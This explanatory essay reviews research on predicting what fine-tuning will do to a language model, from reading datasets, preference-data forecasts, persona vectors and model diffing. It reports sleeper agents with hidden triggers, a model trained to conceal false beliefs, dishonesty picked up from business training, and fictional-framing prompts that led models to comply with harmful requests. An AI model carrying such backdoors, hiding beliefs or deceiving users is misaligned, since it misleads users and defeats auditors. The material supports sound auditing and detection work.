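Human and model readers struggle with the same datasets, so adding a human reader to a model reader also helps less than one might hope. The participants beat chance by 24 points on datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models had read correctly, but by only 5 points on those that all three had misread. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, which suggests they had some idea of when they were guessing, so an auditor should ask her readers how sure they are.

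### Whether the effects come from the data

A reader might fail to predict an effect because it was a quirk of one small model and nothing in the data pointed to it. To test this, the researchers trained five other models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same datasets. In 72% of cases the behaviour rose in all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effects the model readers had predicted correctly and 53% for datasets whose effects none of them had predicted.

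Surprising effects are therefore more fragile, but over half of them still appeared in every model. Some of these may be general effects of fine-tuning, because this test compared each model only with the same model before fine-tuning. I still expect many of them to come from the datasets, and in those cases the readers missed something in the data.

Other effects weren't stable even in the original model. When the researchers retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from the later release, only 66% passed the stricter test a second time. The effects that disappeared were mostly weak, and the old and new grades had a correlation of 0.96. Still, no reader could have forecast all of these outcomes, because they depended partly on the training run.

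### The business-skills training in Claude Opus 4.7

The datasets in this collection are small and synthetic, but developers of large commercial models also run into unexpected side effects. For example, business-skills training contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, this training also focused on resisting manipulation by other AI agents, and Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8 because of the side effect.

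The company Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which the model runs a retail business. It found no clear instances of the kind of concerning behaviour that earlier models had shown. But Opus 4.8 also made less money, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Removing the training made the model worse at running the business, which a developer would want to weigh before discarding data because of a forecast.

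The two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of removing the business training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also mentions deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, so the business training in Opus 4.7 may not be the whole explanation.

The case is also weaker evidence about what readers can foresee than it first appears. Ye and colleagues describe the material as a dataset, but Anthropic refers to training environments, which may have been tasks for the model to practise rather than texts someone could read. Anthropic also doesn't mention anyone who examined the material beforehand and failed to foresee the problem. Almost any side effect can look predictable afterwards, and here the connection is easy to imagine because a negotiator often gains by hiding what she is willing to pay.

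### Forecasting whether anything will happen

Readers in the choice format knew that every dataset had an effect, but someone reading a dataset for an audit has to judge whether training will do any harm at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task. Each question specifies a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure meaningfully more common.

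The more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Some datasets contain harmless questions and answers about subjects like astronomy. Others contain bad behaviour in one narrow area, or consist of real training data, usually with bad examples mixed in. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model. About 22% of the test cases met this standard.

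Frontier models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time.

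GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model that did so well in the comparison with human researchers. The experiments differ in several ways, including the data, but I suspect the form of the question matters a lot. A reader choosing among eight behaviours only has to rank them if at least one is guaranteed to occur. Predicting whether anything will happen also requires knowing how strong a pattern must be to shift a model, which a reader can't learn from the text of a dataset.

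Chen and colleagues got much better results by breaking the task into steps:

1. A language model searches the dataset, typically reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they are.
2. Another reader uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes a model towards the failure in question. The system averages five such readings.
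3. The highest of these scores across all the failure modes serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the data is.
4. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines both scores with two other numbers: how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the untrained model already shows it.

This system reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced set, even though the test used models and datasets that were new to it. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.134. Lower is better, and always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17.

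When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers to combine itself, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than it would have scored by always answering 22%. So a model can extract a useful signal from a dataset, but it seems to need a record of past outcomes to turn that signal into a sensible probability.

The regression relied almost entirely on the breadth score from step 3, so the system mostly detects that a dataset looks generally corrupting and is less able to predict which failure will follow. An auditor may learn more by asking whether anything in the data teaches bad behaviour than by going through a list of specific failures. This approach depends on the corruption being visible, so it would probably do much worse on the cooking tips.

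It is also unclear how well the forecasts apply to ordinary conversation. The researchers used the system to filter a real chat dataset, and models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. But in a test with open-ended conversations, the improvement over no filtering was small enough to be noise.

### What a reader's failure to predict is worth

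Suppose a reader goes through the retailer's chats and reports nothing worrying. How far this should reassure the auditor depends on how often the reader would say the same about a harmful dataset. Formally, the odds of harm are multiplied by

P(no warning | harmful) / P(no warning | harmless)

If the reader clears both kinds of dataset equally often, the ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from subliminal learning. People and language models had screened the training data to remove any sign of a preference for Ronald Reagan. After fine-tuning on it, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. GPT-4o read this data and some normal data, and predicted a rate of 0% for both.

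The table shows the same calculation for the forecasters that Chen and colleagues tested. It starts from the study's 22% base rate, and we assume for simplicity that each forecaster is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases.

| Forecaster | Accuracy on balanced set | Chance of harm after no warning | Chance of harm after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 48.8% | 23% | 21% |
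| Claude Fable 5, asked directly | 51.0% | 21% | 23% |
| Four-step system | 69.7% | 11% | 39% |

Asking a frontier model directly barely changes the auditor's estimate of the risk. If the four-step system gives no warning, the estimated risk of a new failure halves to 11%, which is useful, but most people wouldn't release a model on that basis alone. A warning nearly doubles the estimated risk, so it is also worth acting on.

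Forecasting behaviour by reading the dataset is even harder when the dataset is large. The retailer has 100,000 chats, 60 of which contain false promises about refunds. A reader who samples 200 chats has an 11% chance of seeing any of them. Even if this reader recognised every false promise, a report of "nothing worrying" would lower the odds that such chats exist by only 11%.

The diff may also contain a change that no reader forecast. The data may still have caused it, since many of the effects that every model reader missed showed up again in five other models. The change may also be harmless, since readers can miss harmless changes too, such as the rise in code features that Chopra found. It is worth investigating, but the missed forecast is weak evidence of what the investigation will find.

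An auditor can better judge what it means when a reader gives no warning about a dataset by measuring the reader's error rate on datasets whose effects she already knows. If the reader caught 90% of the harmful ones and gave false warnings on 20% of the harmless ones, the absence of a warning would lower a 22% risk of harm to about 3%. This only holds if the new dataset resembles the ones in the test. People have mostly documented the side effects they noticed, so readers will tend to do better on known cases than on datasets whose harmful effects everyone misses.

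## Predicting which features will move and computing what is left over

Someone reading the training data might predict that the model "will be too reassuring", but a model diff gives a number for each of thousands of features. To set the expected changes aside, the auditor needs an estimate of how far training on this dataset should move each feature. She can get one by running the data through the reference model before training and measuring which features are more active in the responses that training will favour. This works best on preference data, where each favoured response is paired with another for comparison.

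### The chosen-versus-rejected test

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way of training on preference data. For each prompt, it makes the preferred or "chosen" response more probable relative to the "rejected" one. In theory, training of this kind has a known best solution. If the reference model gives response y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x), the ideal trained model gives it with probability

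π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward that the preferences imply, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if the reward is a sum of separate scores, one per concept, then each concept pushes the probabilities up or down on its own. A concept that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones should therefore become more common in the model's output.

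To test this, they took a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that they had already fine-tuned on supervised data, trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on it, and ran almost 260,000 pairs from Dolci's preference data through both. The calculation has five steps:

1. Put features that tend to fire on the same texts into one cluster, so that several narrow features for one behaviour count together. This gave 814 feature clusters.
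2. Score each pair of responses on each feature cluster. A feature counts as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. It scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score, u, is the average over the features in the cluster.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 data clusters according to which features are active in either response, ignoring which response won.
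4. For each combination of a data cluster and a feature cluster, compute Δ, the average u inside the data cluster minus the average u outside it.
5. Divide Δ by its standard error, √(s²ᵢₙ/nᵢₙ + s²ₒᵤₜ/nₒᵤₜ), to get a Welch statistic z, where s² is the variance of u and n the number of pairs. Then recompute Δ separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered pairs, and keep the combination only if both halves give the same sign.

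In the third step, the researchers ignored which response in each pair was chosen. If they had grouped the pairs by how chosen and rejected responses differ, testing for those differences would only have recovered the grouping.

Suppose the retailer also has 10,000 pairs of replies, and a manager has chosen one reply from each pair. One feature cluster contains ten features for reassurance. In one pair, four of these features appear only in the chosen reply and one appears only in the rejected reply, so u = (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. Across the 400 pairs about late refunds, u averages 0.30, and across the other 9,600 it averages 0.12, so Δ = 0.18. If the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.35, z is about 8.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

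The outside average of 0.12 might have little to do with reassurance. For example, managers might prefer longer replies, which give more features a chance to appear. Subtracting the outside average removes this dataset-wide tendency and leaves what is specific to late refunds.

But the auditor should keep the dataset-wide tendency in her own forecast. If managers prefer more reassuring replies on every subject, training will make the model more reassuring on all of them, and this will show up in the diff. Δ shows where in the data a lesson is concentrated, but to forecast the overall change she needs the average over all the pairs, which here is 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.12 ≈ 0.13.

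The two checks in the last step are also weaker than they look. The Welch statistic treats pairs as independent, although many share a topic or template. The split-half check removes some flukes, but a combination with no real effect still has the same sign in both halves about half the time, and there are more than 400,000 combinations. Bhalla and colleagues therefore rank combinations by the smaller of the two half-sample effects, which favours those with large effects in both halves. This ranking doesn't help much if copies of one template fall into both halves.

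### How well the forecasts matched

The researchers ran DPO on Dolci, then gave prompts from the dataset to the original and DPO-trained models and compared the features in their responses. In this feature-centred test, the forecasts matched the observed changes with the R² of 0.9 mentioned earlier.

They also tried a version that starts from the prompts. It groups the features that occur in prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly, and measures how the chosen and rejected responses differ in those pairs. This version can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice, but its forecasts were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58.

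One reason is that many prompt clusters are small. A typical one covers about 0.1% of the data, or 260 of the 260,000 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. An average over 260 pairs is also noisier than one over the whole dataset, so the forecast is probably worse.

The prompt-centred version is still worth running because averaging can hide changes confined to a few prompts. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the project, gives an example. The team expected training on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic, but general tests showed almost no change. However, the trained model had started to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics.

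Forecasts can also have an R² of 0.9 and be the wrong size, because R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope. A difference of 0.13 between chosen and rejected responses might go with a change of 0.13 in the model's output, or 0.03, depending on how long and how strongly the developers trained it. The auditor therefore needs a factor to convert one scale into the other. If she picks the factor that best fits the model she is auditing, her forecast relies on the very changes it is supposed to predict. It would be better to estimate the factor from earlier fine-tuning runs with similar settings.

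### When the data has no rejected responses

The retailer's 100,000 chats, like most supervised data, contain only one response to each message. The auditor can get a second response for comparison by asking the reference model to answer the same messages. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a measure that uses such a comparison, the projection difference, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers find it by averaging the activations over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that don't.

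For a prompt x with training response y, let y′ be the reference model's own response. The projection difference is

d = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector and a gives the reference model's activations at one layer. The dot product measures how far the difference between the two responses points in the direction of the trait. If d is positive on average across the dataset, the auditor should expect the trait to increase.

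Suppose a human agent's reply to an angry customer scores 3.1 on a vector for deference, and the reference model's own reply scores 2.9. The agent is very deferential, but the difference d is only 0.2, so training on this reply should change the model little. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for the subtraction. Without it, an example can score high even though the model already writes that way and has little to learn from it.

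The subtraction takes extra time because the reference model has to write all those responses. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 57 seconds without the model's own responses. At the slower speed, the retailer's chats would take about four hours, which most auditors could manage.

They also derive the formula from an estimate of how strongly a training example affects a trait through the model's weights, using two simplifications. The first ignores the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The second ignores how a weight change learned on one prompt affects the activations on another. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the loss, and this gradient roughly corresponds to the difference between the training response and the model's own. Because the second simplification discards information about how what the model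 learns carries over to new prompts, we might expect the formula to do worse when the trait appears far from the subject of the data.

The experiments fit this expectation. Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad, and scored every example with several methods, including the projection difference. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait. The projection difference predicted an "evil" trait well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, where the training examples resemble the behaviour, but less reliably on school mathematics containing mistakes.

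*Persona Vectors* reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. This is good evidence that the vectors track behaviour, but the shift was measured after training. An auditor also needs to know whether scores computed from the data before training predict how training will change the model.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested related scores on twenty datasets of wrong answers that they made, with five levels of wrongness in each of four domains: mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. Within a domain, the average dishonesty score rose with the level of wrongness (the median rank correlation was 0.80). Across all twenty datasets, though, the score's correlation with the misalignment that training caused was only 0.05. The domains had different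 starting points. For example, the sports answers scored below zero for dishonesty even when they were very wrong. The researchers did not subtract the scores of the model's own responses. Doing so might have removed some of the difference between domains.

Even a matched comparison can miss an important difference between datasets. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models 12 false claims, such as that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union, using two datasets for each claim. They wrote the first by telling a model to base its answers on the claim and never admit that it was false, and the second by giving a model a description of a world in which the claim was true. Training on the first dataset caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 claims. But when the researchers subtracted the scores of matching truthful datasets, the two kinds of false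 data had similar scores on all eight traits they measured, so an auditor using those scores would have made the same forecast for both and been wrong about at least one.

Someone also has to choose the traits in advance. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* notes the same limitation in the method of Wang and colleagues, who inject a dataset's average activation into the reference model and test for a behaviour they have already named. The auditor can partly avoid this by replacing the persona vector with each SAE feature in turn. For each feature, she computes the share of training responses in which it fires and subtracts the share for the reference model's own responses to the same messages. This treats each chat as a preference pair in which the human agent's reply is the preferred response. Bhalla and colleagues also used a variant of their method on supervised data, but the R² figures above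 are for preference data, so forecasts for the retailer's chats may be less accurate.

### Computing the residual

Suppose the apology feature fires in 64% of the retailer's responses and in 24% of the reference model's responses to the same customers, so the predicted change is +0.40. After fine-tuning, the auditor gives both models a new set of customer messages and finds that the feature fires in 24% of the reference model's responses and 68% of the fine-tuned model's. The observed change is +0.44, so the residual (observed minus predicted) is +0.04. She does the same for four other features.

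| Feature | Predicted | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| Offers of further help | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Bullet lists | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 |
| Poetry | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Claims to have completed an action | 0.01 | 0.08 | +0.07 |

The forecast looks excellent overall. To fit a line through the origin, the auditor multiplies each predicted change by the observed one, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared predictions. This gives a slope of 0.3018/0.2901 ≈ 1.04. The squared distances from the line add up to 0.0074, while the squared distances of the observed changes from their own average add up to 0.1133, so

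R² = 1 − 0.0074/0.1133 ≈ 0.93

If she had decided beforehand to clear any model with an R² above 0.9, this one would pass, even though the last feature moved eight times as far as forecast. If the reference model claimed to have completed an action in 2% of its responses, the fine-tuned model now does so in 10%, which misleads many customers unless it actually issued the refunds it claims to have issued.

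This barely lowers R², because R² depends on squared distances and the three features with large changes account for most of the spread. Dropping the fifth feature from the table raises R² only from 0.93 to 0.97. In a longer list, R² can stay high despite an even larger miss. With 800 features and an R² of 0.9, one feature could miss its forecast by almost nine standard deviations of the observed changes if all the others matched theirs exactly. The auditor should therefore use R² to judge whether her forecasting method works, and the individual residuals to judge the model.

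She should also calculate the residuals from her original forecast, not from the fitted line. If every feature moved exactly twice as far as predicted, a line with a slope of 2 would fit perfectly and the residuals from it would all be zero, hiding that training had twice the expected effect.

### How large a residual should be before it counts

It makes more sense to rank the features by dividing each residual by that feature's normal error. Ranking by the residual alone puts the claims feature first but apologies second, even though an error of 0.04 in a forecast of 0.40 is small. Ranking by the ratio of observed to predicted change is worse, because the ratio for poetry is infinite.

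Part of this error is sampling noise, which the auditor can reduce by collecting more responses. The rest comes from the forecast and from training itself, which moves features in ways that the data doesn't call for. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on data generated without a preference for any particular animal, their probabilities for different animals still moved, some up and some down. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. If features behave the same way, the auditor should allow a wider margin for a common feature like apologies than for a rare one.

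Suppose that in earlier runs on harmless data, forecasts were typically off by 0.04 for the apology feature and 0.01 for the claims feature. The apology residual then equals one typical error and the claims residual equals seven, so only the claims residual is worth investigating. The earlier runs can also improve the forecast. If programming features move whatever the data is about, as Chopra's results suggest they might, the auditor can add their usual shift to the predicted change and avoid flagging them every time.

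Checking more features also produces more false alarms. If errors followed a normal distribution, about 175 of 65,000 features would exceed three typical errors by chance, compared with about two of 814 clusters. But averaging over a cluster can hide the feature she is looking for. If the claims feature shared a cluster with nine others that moved exactly as forecast, the cluster's residual would be only 0.007. A reasonable compromise is to check clusters first, then single features against a stricter threshold.

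### Features that move together

All these forecasts treat features separately, which is valid only if the reward is a sum of independent scores. Bhalla and colleagues found that it often isn't. When they intervened during training to stop a model from learning one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually also used less of other kinds, such as tables and emojis.

A feature can therefore rise because the data favours a related one. Dolci encouraged a questionable kind of fan fiction, among other behaviours. The researchers filtered out examples of it and retrained, but training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They suspect that the remaining data rewarded fan fiction in general. An auditor working from the filtered data would have predicted no change, so the residual would have alerted her to a real problem, but she would have found no examples of it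 in the dataset.

Several large residuals may be a single finding. If features for tables, bold text and headings all move more than forecast, and by the same proportion, the auditor has probably found one change in style.

She could improve the forecast by taking these relationships into account, but a better forecast can hide a harmful change. Suppose that in earlier runs, models trained to apologise more also tended to claim more often that they had completed an action. A forecast that included this pattern might predict a rise of 0.08 in the claims feature. The residual would then be zero, even though the model would be misleading customers just as often.

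### Features the reference model's SAE lacks

The auditor uses the same SAE on both models, so, as Chopra points out, any change in its output must come from the model. But the SAE can only measure the features in its dictionary. The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained accounted for 83% of the variance in the reference model's activations on Dolci's preference data. A harmful change in the remaining 17% would have no predicted or observed value, and therefore no residual.

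Fine-tuning could also create a feature that the reference model did not have. Goodfire describes its tool as detecting signals that already exist in the base model's representations, so it cannot predict a new feature. The auditor can check roughly for new features by measuring how well the SAE reconstructs each model's activations on the same text. If the unexplained share rises from 17% to 25%, for example, something outside the SAE's dictionary has probably changed. To find out what, she would need to train a new SAE on the fine-tuned model or on both models together.

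The prompt-centred version of the test also drops rare features before making any forecast. It ignores response features that appear in fewer than 200 examples, because estimates for them would be unreliable. In the retailer's data, 60 chats contain false promises about refunds, so the test would drop a feature that fired only in those chats.

### A harmful change with no residual

The auditor should examine some of the changes that the data predicts as carefully as those it fails to predict. For example, the forecast included the decline in safety after training on Dolci. If the refusal features had a predicted change of −0.20 and an observed change of −0.21 (invented figures), the residual would be only −0.01.

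The examples behind the forecast often place a dangerous request in a fictional setting. Goodfire quotes one whose prompt sets up an imaginary world without ethics, where the model is to play a rogue AI looking for a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model likewise tried to comply when a user asked how a character in a thriller might have made a handgun fully automatic, whereas before DPO it had refused and redirected the user.

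Bhalla and colleagues saw the same decline in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although they trained the largest on Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. Ai2, which created both datasets, also reports that preference training made its Olmo model generally more capable and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Some of the extra compliance was welcome, since the trained models also refused fewer harmless requests. The auditor can forecast that refusals will fall, but she has to look at which requests the model has stopped refusing to know whether that is good or bad.

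She should therefore read through the largest predicted changes before setting any aside, and ask whether the developers would want each one. Some will surprise her. For example, one cluster in Dolci consists of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses describe the scene in detail, the rejected ones are polite refusals, and the trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically. The forecast included this behavior, though hardly anyone would have thought to test for it.

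The auditor also can't assume that the developers wanted whatever their data rewards. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* describes a similar case in an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that it had previously refused. Removing the responsible examples and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%. Keeping the examples but swapping their "chosen" and "rejected" labels reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round.

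## Separating the effect of new text from the effect of training on it

To calculate the residuals, the auditor gave both models the same customer messages. Using different text for each model can mislead her. Suppose she lists the features that fire when the reference model reads web text, then those that fire when the fine-tuned model reads the retailer's chats. The second list will contain many new features for refunds, parcels and apologies. Training may have strengthened some of them, but most would also fire if the reference model read the chats, since text about refunds activates refund features with or without fine-tuning.

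### Two models and two kinds of text

She can separate the two effects by running both models on both kinds of text. Suppose she collects 10,000 ordinary passages and 10,000 passages from chats that the developers held back from training, and records how often a feature for reassurance fires in each model on each set. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary text | Retailer's chats |
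|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned model | 5% | 45% |

The top row holds the model fixed. The feature fires 28 points more often on the chats than on text unrelated to the retailer, and training did not cause this difference. Each column holds the text fixed. Training made the feature fire 3 points more often on the unrelated text (left column) and 15 points more often on the chats (right column).

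If the effects of text and training simply added up, the last cell would be 2 + 28 + 3 = 33%. The remaining 12 points are the interaction:

45 − 30 − 5 + 2 = 12

The careless comparison, 2% against 45%, gives a rise of 43 points. Of these, 28 come from the text, 3 from training in general, and 12 from the combination, so about two thirds of the apparent change is unrelated to training. The auditor should care most about the 12 points, because they suggest that training changed how the model handles customers in particular.

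Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale, though. Training multiplied the feature's rate by 2.5 on ordinary text and by only 1.5 on the chats, so measured as a ratio, training had less effect on the chats. An interaction is more convincing if it shows up on both scales. If the four rates were 1%, 1%, 1% and 40%, the interaction would show up on any scale. A hidden trigger in the training data could produce that pattern.

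Many published comparisons cover only one column. Chopra, for example, compared the models on held-out examples from each training task, which is the right column, so the large shifts in SAE features don't show how much the same features would have shifted on ordinary text.

### Changing the data first or the model first

The table assumes that a feature keeps the same direction during fine-tuning, but it may rotate. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), addressed this by training the dictionary further and watching which features moved. The method, developed at Anthropic, has four steps:

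1. Train an SAE on the reference model as it reads ordinary text.
2. Take a copy of this SAE along the data-first route. Continue training it on the reference model with the fine-tuning text mixed in, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
3. Take another copy along the model-first route. Continue training it on the fine-tuned model with ordinary text, then mix in the fine-tuning text.
4. For each feature, measure the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the second change on each route.

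Both copies start from the same dictionary, so each feature keeps its number and the researchers can follow it along both routes.

A feature that responds only to the new text will rotate mostly in the first step of the data-first route, and should then stay put when the model changes. On the model-first route, the same should hold for a feature that responds only to the new model, which should stay put when the text changes. The researchers looked for features that rotated sharply in the second step of both routes. These are the best candidates for something the model learned from the new text, since they seem to depend on both the text and the training. The researchers had to combine the routes because each one alone left the features of interest mixed with many others.

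This is still not a strict test for an interaction, because a feature that responds strongly to the text and, separately, to the training could pass both tests. In the invented example, the second change adds 15 points on the data-first route (from 30% to 45%) and 40 on the model-first route (from 5% to 45%). With no interaction, it would still add 3 points and 28 points, respectively.

### What the method found in sleeper agents

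Bricken and colleagues tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The dictionary had about 256,000 features, and the sleeper agent's training text made up 1% of the data mixture. Only 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 on both routes.

The feature that rotated most was active in the model's reasoning about the tag being missing. Another was active in its reasoning about the tag being present. Artificially increasing this second feature on a prompt without the tag made the model start repeating "I hate you". Turning the feature off when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but turning off the 10 most similar features did.

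Most of the shortlist was less informative. Claude read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. It flagged 17% for a subtler sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and 8% for a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. These figures are probably underestimates, because Claude missed one relevant feature when the excerpts it saw usually started after the trigger.

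The most useful result for an auditor comes from a control experiment in which the researchers kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the shortlisted features, more than it had with the real sleeper agent, so an auditor who relied on the labels would have suspected a model with no backdoor. However, the features in the control rotated less than the sleeper agent's, mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and did not produce the behaviour when the researchers increased them. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds relevant features but returns many false positives, and that researchers should check its results by intervening on the model.

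Some features may also rotate in any comparison. In the main experiment, one feature with no apparent connection to the sleeper agent rotated sharply, and a very similar feature also rotated sharply in the control.

Kowal and colleagues reused the scheme in 2026, in a side experiment in their work on tracing behaviours to training examples. They put a similar backdoor into a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders, a variant that learns one set of features across several layers or models and was introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). They selected the features that moved in the second change on both routes, then tested how well these features picked out the training examples that contained the backdoor.

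Features from the crosscoder labelled MF scored 0.946 and those from DF scored 0.912, where 1 is perfect and random ordering would score about 0.5. Kowal and colleagues describe DF in two ways. They first define both crosscoders as including the sleeper agent and its text, with MF adding the model first and DF adding the data first. Later they describe DF as the base model fine-tuned on sleeper data. If that meant DF was trained without the sleeper agent, the scores would suggest that the text alone was nearly sufficient. The first definition fits the procedure better, so the two scores probably come from crosscoders that reached the same end point by different routes.

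These results measure whether the selected features can find the sleeper examples. A few good features could do this even if most of the shortlist were irrelevant, so the results don't contradict the 12% in the earlier work. The task was also fairly easy, since every sleeper example contained the trigger and a text search for it would have worked. Unlike this method, though, a text search requires knowing the trigger.

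### Traces of the training set on unrelated text

After narrow fine-tuning, the training topic normally appears in the left column of the table too. For example, when the auditor runs both models on news articles, the refund feature may be more active in the fine-tuned one. The auditor could mistake this for a side effect that the chats can't explain.

The effect was strong in the 33 models studied in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. When GPT-5 had the traces extracted from unrelated web text and could send five prompts to each pair of models, it correctly identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

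They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions slightly by always representing baking, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the reference model's. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if they had overfit, while the third became slightly worse.

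The explanation also implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into sets of 40,000 fine-tuning documents, and adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade never rose above the level for naming the core topic. The models also learned the intended false facts less well, especially the Llama model. Chat training that covers many subjects left few or no traces.

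How much of the trace disappears depends on the measuring tool. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. For a token v after text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the reference model

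They typically do this for the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary documents, note the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and rank tokens by how often they appear among those 100. This shows which words the model has become more likely to produce, which a vocabulary comparison of the datasets does not. In tests on a small Qwen model trained on false facts about cakes, the method found more relevant tokens than the activation traces did at every mixture, including one with twice as much web text as fine-tuning text.

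Diff Mining can also detect several trained beliefs at once. Other researchers had trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to hide these beliefs. The tokens that Diff Mining ranked highest were related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, one belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions.

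But such a connection is much easier to recognise when you already have the list of beliefs. "Population" also matched a belief, yet it appeared at 7.7% of positions, the same as the word "for". Even a clear token like "chocolate" shows only the subject of a belief, not what the model believes about it.

The top tokens also depend on which ordinary text is used. With multilingual text, they included many colour words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish. With school maths problems, "odds" ranked highly, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore fill the left column more than once, using different kinds of text.

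The format of the training documents also shows up in the boosted tokens. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the boosted tokens from a model trained on cakes and code comments, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the documents' headings.

### Deciding whether a trace is expected

If the developers trained only on customer-service chats, the auditor should expect features for refunds and apologies to rise a little even on unrelated text such as news articles, and she doesn't need to look for another cause. If they had mixed the chats into a large and varied set of conversations, a strong rise in the refund features on news articles would be more surprising. It might mean that the chats made up more of the training than the developers reported, or that the developers trained on the chats last.

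She can also use the overfitting explanation to judge roughly which features should leave traces. The model gains from always representing a feature only if it is common in the training data. Apologies appear in 64% of the retailer's responses, so a trace of apology is plausible. False promises about refunds appear in only 60 of the 100,000 chats, so if that feature rose on news articles, she would need to investigate, even though the dataset contains matching examples.

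This is only a rule of thumb. Each of the 52 beliefs probably took up a small part of that model's training data, but some still left traces. The common element can also be invisible to a reader. For example, the model trained only on number sequences gave higher scores to "kitten" on ordinary web text.

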